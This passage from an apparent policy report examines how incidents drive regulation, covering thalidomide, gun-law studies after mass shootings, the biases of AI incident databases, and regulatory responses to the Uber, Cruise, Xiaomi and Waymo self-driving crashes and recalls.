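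Thalidomide therefore seems to have been nearly the only cause of the safety clauses that FDA officials wrote in 1962, and a justification for the older clauses on advertising and generics. The effectiveness requirement, which may have been the most consequential part of the law, is harder to classify. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the following decade. In 1974 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the new rules for a similar fall, according to Econlib, but comparing one decade with the next can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes.

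Critics still treat the law as an overreaction. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a paper on the inefficiency of drug development, calls it "crisis-driven regulatory panic". That description fits the last three months before the law passed better than the previous three years, when Kefauver was holding hearings and the Senate showed little interest.

The disaster also appears to have delayed a law on medical devices, which Congress did not pass until 1976. The lawyer Peter Barton Hutt recalled in a 1996 interview that Congress had been about to regulate devices but set the subject aside to deal with drugs. MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* (2023) tells this story, which rests on Hutt's memory alone.

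### Looking only at the disasters that led to rules

Thalidomide is one of many such incidents. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, calls the history of high-tech regulation "a path studded with incidents" and describes several. Applying the four roles and four tests makes these examples look less alike.

In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, off the British coast, killed 167 people. The British government then moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy department, which also had an interest in production, to the Health and Safety Executive, and required operators to prepare a safety case for every installation. This fits the failure well, but officials copied an existing approach from Norway.

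An accident at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, in 1976 exposed residents to the highest dioxin levels known in any population. Lupo says the accident gave a strong push to the European directive on industries that handle dangerous substances, so it seems to have sped up the directive.

Aviation's language rules were based on several accidents rather than one. In 2008 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, began a programme to improve the language skills of pilots and air traffic controllers. It drew on an analysis of seven accidents between 1976 and 2001 that killed a total of 1,460 people. The last of them happened seven years before the programme began, which is much too long for a policy window, so the research on accumulated experience fits the case better than the idea of a policy window does.

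The change in American car safety rules hardly involved an incident. About 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads in 1966, and Lupo says that this toll helped to change the aim of regulation. Earlier rules had tried to prevent crashes, but from the late 1960s regulators also expected manufacturers to protect people in crashes, with seat belts and later airbags. This case shows that a statistical indicator of harm can sometimes change rules, at least when the number is very large.

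Lupo's history cannot show how often incidents change rules, because it includes only cases in which rules changed. On AI, Lupo says only that it is plausible that highly publicised cases affected the European Union's AI Act.

### A measured case: mass shootings and state gun laws

To find out how often incidents change rules, a researcher needs many incidents, places where none occurred, and a complete record of the rules. American gun policy offers all three, because each state writes most of its own gun laws. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019; final version in the *Journal of Public Economics*, 2020) covers 20,409 gun bills introduced in the 50 states between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It also covers 169 mass shootings, defined as those that killed at least four people other than the shooter, excluding gang violence, other crime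 and family killings.

They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that one state has a mass shooting, and its legislators introduce 20 gun bills in the year before and 26 in the year after. A rise of 30% looks large, but bills in states without a shooting rose from 20 to 22 over the same period, or by 10%. Dividing 1.3 by 1.1 gives 1.18, so the shooting accounts for a rise of about 18%. Luca and colleagues did this for all the states and years at once with the formula

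E(y) = exp(α + λ + βS + controls),

where E(y) is the expected number of bills in a state in a given year. The term α is fixed for each state and allows for states that always produce many bills, while λ is fixed for each year and allows for national changes. S is 1 if the state had a mass shooting the year before and 0 otherwise. The controls include such things as whether the legislature met that year. A shooting multiplies the expected number of bills by e^β.

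The method assumes that the states would have followed parallel trends without the shootings. Luca and colleagues checked that existing gun laws and earlier bills did not predict where shootings happened. They also assigned imaginary shootings to states at random and found no effect.

In slides under the same title, Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra estimate β at 0.145, a rise of about 15%, or two to three extra bills in an average state. The standard error is 0.071, so the 95% range runs from less than 1% to about 33%. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The estimate may also understate the total effect, because the formula cannot detect a shooting that made every state act at once. The number of bills jumped nationwide after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012.

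The 169 mass shootings killed 940 people, about 0.1% of the 856,897 gun deaths in the United States between 1989 and 2014. Poliquin and colleagues estimate that each death in a mass shooting had roughly 125 times as much effect on the number of bills as an ordinary gun homicide.

"Many times greater" is a safer description than "125 times", because the ratio is uncertain. It comes from dividing an estimate of 1.427 for mass shootings by one of 0.011 for ordinary homicides (the published figures are rounded, so they don't give exactly 125). The standard error of the smaller estimate is 0.048, more than four times the estimate. Ordinary homicides may have had no effect at all, which would make the ratio meaningless. At the top of their 95% range, about 0.105, the ratio would still be nearly 14.

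News coverage may explain part of the difference. Luca and colleagues measured how long the three main television networks spent on guns in the ten days after each shooting and found that an extra hour of coverage was associated with about 13% more bills. But the deadliest shootings also received the most coverage, so they could not tell whether legislators were responding to the news or to the deaths.

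### From bills to laws

Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, and only about one in six of these bills became law. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*, which summarises the published version, breaks the results down by party. After a mass shooting, legislators introduced 50% more bills where Republicans controlled the legislature and 11% more where Democrats did. Republican-controlled legislatures also passed 120% more laws that made it easier to buy, own or carry guns. Luca and colleagues found no significant increase in laws that tightened gun control under either party.

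The finding about tightening is weaker than it sounds. For Democratic legislatures, the estimates are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third in tightening. Luca and colleagues also had paid readers classify the laws from summaries, and could use only the 37% that two readers agreed were tightening or loosening. The 2019 draft found more tightening under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people, but this was based on only 11 cases.

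Massacres have sometimes made guns easier to carry, because many Republican legislators thought that armed bystanders could stop an attack. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state let schools arm teachers. Texas expanded its training for armed school staff after a shooting at Santa Fe High School. Such laws pass the text test because they respond directly to what happened. The test can show that legislators had an incident in mind, but not which remedy they would choose.

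Supporters of gun rights, who often wanted looser laws, were also better prepared to push for changes after a shooting. Luca and colleagues cite evidence that gun rights supporters were more likely than supporters of gun control to write letters and donate money. Gun control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association.

Legislators themselves seem to change their minds very little after a mass shooting. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2026) scored 14,585 state legislators on their gun votes between 2011 and 2022, using a gun control group's ratings of 15,299 bills. It compared legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with others, before and after. Across 53 shootings, the average change was close to zero, and the data rule out a shift larger than about 0.2 standard deviations, which is modest next to the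 usual differences between legislators.

Two Republicans who represented the area around Sandy Hook were exceptions and supported Connecticut's strict new gun law. But one Republican in California told Chen and Kappelman that party leaders had warned that each tweet about gun control would cost $1 million to defend at the next election. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the threat, but they found that this legislator posted nothing about a gun policy proposal for 181 days after the shooting.

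Together, the two studies show that after a shooting, legislators vote on more gun bills but mostly keep their opinions, so the result depends on which party has the majority. Mass shootings are an extreme case because American parties are unusually divided over guns, and an accident with a delivery robot might change more minds. But the company could not assume that the new rule would be a ban. Residents might have prepared one, or an industry group might have prepared a state bill that would stop cities from passing one.

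The direction can also change as groups organise. Sandy Hook led to the creation of Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun control group backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. According to UCLA Anderson Review, states passed 42 laws tightening gun control in 2020 and 14 loosening it. By then, more than 400 towns and cities had passed resolutions opposing enforcement of the stricter laws.

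## What AI incident databases record and miss

The study of American gun laws began with a list of 169 mass shootings, including those not followed by a new law. Nobody has an equally good list of AI failures. The nearest substitutes are incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI failures that volunteers and software compile mostly from the news.

AI incident databases rely on the news because few laws require companies to report failures, and fewer make the reports public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviews these laws. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities, who have no duty to publish the reports. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a handful of developers and only the most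 serious events. Self-driving vehicle crashes are an exception, because the US road safety agency, NHTSA, collects reports of them.

### Who collects the reports

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID), modeling it on the databases that help airlines learn from each other's accidents. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. The database accepts any event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The Chicago robot that went through a bus shelter would qualify, and in principle so would each of the invented company's 2,000 yearly bumps.

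Volunteers send in links, mostly to news articles, and editors decide what to list. Most contributors submit an article about an incident they happened to read about. By mid-2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It added 148 between May and July 2026, according to the database's blog (Atherton, 2026).

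The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes suggestions from the public, which editors review. Its scope is wider, covering simple algorithms and automation as well as AI, and public controversies as well as harmful events. It focuses particularly on who deployed a system and how openly. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 1,478 of its entries.

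The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which relies mostly on software to collect entries. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and everything else. An incident leads to harm, directly or indirectly, while a hazard plausibly could. The software looks at four days of news at a time, so a death, the lawsuit a month later and the settlement a year after that may become three entries.

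This makes the AIM by far the largest collection. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026, and about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined by 5 December, according to the OECD. Its monthly count of incidents reached 435 at the start of the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The monitor used an older classifier until November 2024. In a test, 89% of the items that classifier flagged were real incidents, according to an OECD note. But the test contained 245 real incidents and 94 similar items that were not, a mix quite unlike a day's news, so the share may have been higher or lower in practice.

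MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AIID's entries by type and severity of harm (MIT, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). Because both rely on the same entries, a trend that appears in both has not been independently confirmed.

The other three also overlap, since they draw on much of the same news. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged them and removed duplicates and AIM entries in which no harm had occurred. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, 6,129 of them from the AIM.

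### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident has to pass through to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm and attribute it to an AI system. Somebody has to record it, and the record has to reach a person who will disclose it. The database's volunteers or software have to capture the report, and the event has to fall within the database's scope.

Suppose, for example, that the delivery robots were much worse at noticing people on the ground and trapped 20 people a year. If each entrapment were as harmful as 100 minor injuries, the entrapments would do as much harm as the 2,000 bumps. All the percentages in this table are invented.

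| Filter | Entrapments that pass | Entrapments left | Bumps that pass | Bumps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 20 | | 2,000 |
| Detection | 100% | 20 | 80% | 1,600 |
| Attribution to AI | 100% | 20 | 50% | 800 |
| Recording | 100% | 20 | 10% | 80 |
| Disclosure | 80% | 16 | 25% | 20 |
| Capture | 75% | 12 | 10% | 2 |
| Scope | 100% | 12 | 50% | 1 |

A person trapped by the robot knows what happened, and an ambulance crew writes it down. Some of the people it bumps don't find the bruise until that evening. Half of the rest blame themselves for not looking, or assume that somebody was steering the robot. Few of them complain, and the company keeps most complaints in its own files. Two reports reach the database's editors, who reject one because it describes bumps in general rather than a particular case.

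The database therefore lists 12 of the 20 entrapments and one of the 2,000 bumps, so an entrapment is 1,200 times as likely as a bump to be listed. No single filter passes entrapments at more than ten times the rate of bumps, but the differences multiply across filters. Repairing one filter would not help much. If the volunteers found every public report of a bump, the database would still list only ten bumps.

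Mengesha and colleagues give more realistic examples. A database is very likely to record a shocking, viral answer from an American chatbot or a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates. It is unlikely to record a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, even if the model harms thousands, because no single victim can afford to pursue a case and no journalist hears of it.

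The incident record needs reports in languages other than English, partly because many scams use a person or institution that people trust locally, according to a roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026). The entries for May to July 2026 included a cluster of reports from Kosovo, which Atherton gives as an example of the clusters that the editors' way of working can produce. A plot of incidents by country would show a sudden rise there even if nothing in Kosovo had changed.

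News outlets also cover some harms more than others. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles from six countries and used a language model to identify and classify the negative effects of AI described in them. Among American outlets, right-leaning ones wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning ones about social, economic and environmental damage. If a database relies on a few dozen regular contributors, the incidents it records probably depend partly on which outlets they read.

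### Exposure and attention

Even a stable set of filters would not turn a count into a rate. The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

listed incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms listed

The AIID's count rose 55% between 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with harm per use either falling or rising. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the database listed the same share of failures, harm per use fell by 22%. If use doubled but journalists covered only half as large a share of failures, harm per use rose by 55%.

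Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from harm in the case of Americans who talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They started from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to the estimated number of American users of all chatbots and got about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Using OpenAI's data on how its successive models handled these conversations, they assumed that chatbots encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in about 60% of cases until July 2025 and in 8% by the end of the year.

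On these figures, exposure tripled while the number of conversations that went badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The estimate treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT, and it uses failure rates from difficult conversations, which probably exaggerate those in ordinary ones. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty, 59% of runs showed more exposure with less harm per conversation, 10% showed more harm per conversation, and the rest were unclear.

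The databases would have given a different impression. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides, but two of the 2025 entries each described large numbers of users, so the 12 together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories from the AIM, it had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

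A broader attempt reached a similar result. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by a company that insures AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined AIID entries, lawsuits and the companies' own moderation figures into an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI. This index roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use, based on user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending, grew by about 350% a year. The ratio of incidents to use therefore fell by about 80% in two years, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions they made by leaving out one or two of the data sources. The ratio probably did fall, but the size of the fall means little because the incident index adds together harms that happened, harms that companies prevented and accusations that no court has tested.

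Attention can also raise a count when the harm hasn't changed, because it changes the share of harms that get listed. Suppose a video of an entrapment makes people angry at delivery robots. Twice as many of the people who are bumped now complain, newspapers report twice as large a share of the complaints, and twice as large a share of the articles reach the AIID. The database would list eight bumps instead of one, although the robots still bumped 2,000 people. An activist could then cite the database as showing an eightfold rise in incidents, which would attract more coverage and could help an availability cascade grow.

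Trout and colleagues point out that AI attracts more attention as its use grows, so the bias in the counts rises along with the exposure that researchers want to compare them with. Editors also lose interest in failures that have become routine, which has the opposite effect. Trout and colleagues suspect that this second effect is much larger, but nobody has measured either. The OECD's monitor shows coverage of incidents rising but falling as a share of all AI news, which could mean that AI is becoming safer or that journalists have more to write about besides incidents.

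Incident counts also depend on how much effort goes into collecting reports. The AIID's count dipped in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to a gap in data collection, not to fewer incidents. Editors also add older cases later, so the figures for past years change, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

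### What happened after the incidents

Three large studies have instead used the databases to find out who responds when an AI system fails. The filters distort their findings less, because a response has to be public to put pressure on anyone, but the filters still affect which failures the researchers see.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AIID held in March 2025. They classified the victims and checked whether the database named the system's developer and its deployer, the organisation that put it to use. They then closely read the 48 incidents to which editors had attached a response, a label meant for official statements by the companies responsible. They found that only five of the 163 reports marked as responses were such statements, and that none of the five gave technical detail that other developers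 could learn from.

Most of the rest recorded what victims, parents, campaigners and legislators did. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9% of the database but 29% of the 48 incidents with a response. Incidents where one organisation was both developer and deployer, and so easiest to blame, made up 45% of the database but 33% of those with a response. With so few incidents, the second gap could be chance, but the first is too large for that. About 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

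In the best-documented case, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly passed around AI-generated nude pictures of more than 30 girls in 2023. The police never recovered an image. Parents organised, one of the girls and her mother lobbied in Washington, and New Jersey promised a new law. Two members of Congress also reintroduced a bill against intimate deepfakes. Because that bill predated the incident, Westfield can at most have sped up federal legislation.

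Popchanovska and colleagues covered far more incidents in less depth. They took 9,705 entries from the AIID, the AIAAIC and the AIM, used one news article for each, and had a language model list any responses to the failure. The model then sorted the responses into 32 types. The model found a response in 6,902 articles, and the researchers classified 6,893 of them.

An investigation was the most common type of response in all three databases. Between 34% and 45% of the classified entries included a lawsuit, a prosecution or some action by a regulator, and 20% to 25% reported that somebody had restricted or withdrawn the system. Only 3% to 4% reported a denial. These figures depend on what gets into the news, so they don't show how often AI failures end in legal action. A lawsuit is often the reason for an article, while a quiet software fix almost never is. A company that says nothing will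 rarely be recorded as denying anything. Many of the responses were only announcements, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether anybody carried them out.

Their figures also vary with how each database collects its entries. The model found no response in 5% of AIID entries, 18% of AIAAIC entries and 35% of AIM entries. AIM uses software to find articles, which probably lets in more general stories about AI risk that describe no particular failure for anyone to respond to.

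In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with an independent record, the risks that companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC regulates the stock market, and publicly traded American companies must tell it about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings by 328 of these companies and used language models to sort both the incidents and the reported risks into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the incident, so they could check whether the company had mentioned that type of risk.

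In half of the cases, the company's filings never mentioned the type of risk involved. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned the first type of risk both before and after the incident but never mentioned the second.

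The filings also changed little after an incident. Of 1,049 incidents whose type of risk the company had not disclosed beforehand, only 99 were followed by disclosure in the next filing or a special report. Companies revised a passage to refer to the incident in 23 of the 1,901 cases. Disclosure of many types of risk grew at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and companies did not simply follow those that had disclosed a risk first. This suggests that they were reacting more to the technology than to their own failures or to one another. Allmendinger and colleagues call this a shared shock, but they could not separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of new laws.

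Matching by type counts even a vague sentence about inaccurate AI as coverage, so the filings probably anticipated fewer than half of the incidents. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. A risk statement to investors is also much weaker than a rule. Still, these filings are one kind of company document that single incidents seldom changed.

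AI incident databases are more useful than Lupo's history for estimating how often incidents change rules, because they include failures that had no effect on the rules as well as those that led to a law. A researcher applying the comparison test could look up every reported case of a robot trapping somebody and see which cities changed their rules. But cases that no journalist covered would be missing, and those are the least likely to have led to a rule, so the researcher would overestimate how often such incidents lead to rules.

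Incident databases are a poor guide to which harm is larger. If the delivery company consulted one before its next release, it would find 12 entrapments for every bump and might conclude that bumps hardly mattered, even though the two did equal harm. The company could learn more from its own records, because its robots' sensors register most collisions and it knows how many miles they drove.

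## Autonomous vehicles: crashes, permits and federal rules

Self-driving cars offer a better test of the idea than most AI systems, because American companies must report their crashes and count their miles. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, sets standards for how vehicles are built and can press companies to issue recalls, which for these cars are usually software updates. States decide who may operate the cars. In California, a company needs a permit from the DMV to put cars on the road and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. The commission wrote its rules for free pilot rides in 2018 and for paid rides in 2020, according to CPUC (2026), which approved a request from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

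### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9.58 p.m., a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. A safety operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends rules but cannot make them. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

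| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle" again, and the software predicts a collision |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |
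| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

Uber's engineers had deliberately built in the gap between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds. They worried about false alarms, so they made the software wait one second before braking hard, to check the hazard or let the operator act. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would only sound the alarm and slow gently. At 43 mph the car had about 23 metres left when the wait began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared over that distance would have cut the speed at impact to about 15 mph, even if Herzberg had not moved any further. Uber had also switched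 off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17.

The Uber operator could have prevented the crash. She was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News, and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn.

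NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names the distracted operator as the probable cause. It also blames Uber for poor risk assessment and operator supervision, which it attributes to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors it lists are that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not supervise the testing properly.

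### What Arizona, Uber and Washington did

Arizona Governor Doug Ducey had welcomed autonomous vehicle testing with an executive order in 2015, and in March 2018, shortly before the crash, he had allowed cars to run with nobody at the wheel. Eight days after the crash, he suspended Uber's testing in a letter, quoted by Fortune (2018), that called the death "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. AZPM, the Arizona public broadcaster, described this as a major step back for the governor. Uber had already halted its tests in every city straight after the crash, so the suspension removed a permission the company was no longer using. Ducey left the executive order in place, and Waymo began charging for rides around Phoenix that December.

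Uber changed more than Arizona did. It closed its Arizona test operation in May 2018. When it resumed testing on Pittsburgh roads that December, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Two years later it sold its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora. Prosecutors found no grounds to charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This outcome broadly matches the results of experiments on how people assign blame when a human and a machine share control.

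The NTSB asked NHTSA to require every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and to check each one. NHTSA (2020) replied in March but left the self-assessments voluntary. A bill to open the national market to driverless cars died in the Senate at the end of 2018. The crash probably hurt its chances, but several Democratic senators were already blocking it over safety.

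California's first rules for cars with no one inside made testing without a driver legal. State officials approved them in February 2018, before Herzberg's death, so they were not a response to it, though they took effect fifteen days after it, on 2 April.

### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA first imposed a binding requirement on the industry in June 2021, more than three years after the Tempe crash. Its Standing General Order required 108 named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated system was running within 30 seconds of impact. The order covered both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which require a human to watch the road. Companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, set off an airbag, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or left a vehicle needing a tow. They had ten days to send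 a fuller report. They also had to report minor crashes of driverless cars every month.

NHTSA issued the order to find out how often such crashes happened, which it could not learn from the news. Ten weeks earlier, two men had died in a Tesla in Spring, Texas, and early reports that nobody was in the driver's seat caused an outcry. But by the time of the order, NHTSA had opened about 30 investigations into Tesla crashes going back to 2016, so no single accident explains it.

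NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rules in 2025. Companies now have five days to report instead of one. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only consequence was a tow, or a minor driverless-car crash if the damage was under $1,000. The number of reports should therefore fall after June 2025 even if the cars drive exactly as before.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A human driver started the crash that led to the end of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two outside reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from engineers.

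At 9.29 p.m. a Cruise car and a Nissan pulled away from a green light side by side. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. As she walked through the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. Oncoming traffic then blocked her, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking first, and its driver later fled.

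The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet in front of it. If the robotaxi had braked then, it would not have touched her. It braked a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel ran over her.

Koopman mainly criticizes what the car did in the next few seconds. The software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which Cruise wanted the car to pull over out of traffic. So about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. Otherwise it might have gone on for 100 feet. One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

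Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car while it was still moving but could not intervene. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without a person's approval, since it had just tracked a pedestrian being hit a few feet away and then lost track of her.

In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had driven about 5 million miles. Like the pinning robot, this failure was severe, easy to picture, and too rare to turn up in ordinary test driving.

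### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's crisis team worked out early the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. Later that day, Cruise staff met officials from the DMV, NHTSA and the city and showed them video. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop, but Cruise insisted it had shown everything. The law firm found that staff had probably tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud, hoping the video would be enough. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it had to file with NHTSA under the 2021 order.

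The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the Public Utilities Commission suspended the company's right to carry passengers. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine senior managers and laid off 24% of its staff. Its penalties in 2024 were $112,500 to the commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to the Justice Department over a false report. In December 2024 GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on robotaxis, stopped funding them and merged what was left of Cruise into its work on driver assistance.

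The recall and the software change clearly came from the crash, and Cruise would have needed both however open it had been. The three penalties came entirely from how Cruise handled the crash afterward, because no agency fined it for hitting or dragging anybody.

It is harder to tell how much of the permit suspension was due to the crash and how much to Cruise's account of it, because the DMV found both that the cars were not safe for the public to use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV knew from 3 October that a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian already struck by someone else, but it let the other cars keep driving for three weeks, so the collision alone was not enough to cause the suspension. The dragging might have been. But when a Cruise car hit a fire engine that August and injured a passenger, the DMV only asked the company to halve its fleet during the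 investigation, and Cruise agreed. Had Cruise described the dragging on the first morning, a smaller fleet or a short suspension until the recall seems more likely than the suspension it received, though the footage was horrible and city officials were already hostile after months of Cruise cars blocking streets and fire engines.

The law firm went further and called the suspension "a direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound". Koopman accepts that the managers behaved badly but points out that this account places too little blame on the engineering. The account also suited a company that needed to put its cars back on the road.

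GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxi business 14 months after the crash, citing the time and money needed to compete with rivals. Waymo had expanded during those months. Cruise lost its permits because of the crash, and the concealment probably made that loss last far longer. The delay made the business look worse to GM, which was already losing billions on it.

### China's driver-assistance rules

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui province and killed three university students. The car had been steering itself at 116 km/h under the driver's supervision when it approached a lane closed for roadworks. It sounded a warning, the driver took over about two seconds later, and the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h.

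On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned about 60 car industry representatives. It told them to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, to stop testing unfinished features on customers, and to seek approval before sending out certain software updates. Many foreign reports attributed this to the crash.

The ministry had called the meeting to carry out a notice that it and the market regulator had issued at the end of February, a month before the crash. That notice tightened control of software updates and barred exaggerated claims about driver assistance. The policy therefore predated the crash, but the crash very likely made the ministry stricter and the companies more obedient. It also gave the public a reason to care about a dry notice on product approval. A draft mandatory safety standard for driver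 assistance followed in September 2025. By July 2026 China was also moving a national standard for more automated cars through approval (Huang, 2026, *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*).

### Waymo's recalls

Since Cruise collapsed, Waymo has run most of the robotaxis in the United States. Its cars have kept repeating a few mistakes that rarely hurt anyone, and no single crash has been its main problem.

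Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, which American drivers must not do while the bus's red lights are flashing. Austin's school district documented 19 cases during the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Waymo issued a recall and said it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. Most of the cases reported to NHTSA happened after that date. In one, a car stopped behind a bus, then drove on with the bus's stop arms still out after a remote worker in Michigan assisted it. A software update would not necessarily prevent a mistake that a person contributed to. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

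The other is driving into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo began offering freeway rides on 12 November 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones in the San Francisco area, and Waymo suspended the rides. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones*, 2026). By then there had been 13 such incidents (Popa, *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, 2026). The cars had driven past signs marking closed ramps (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

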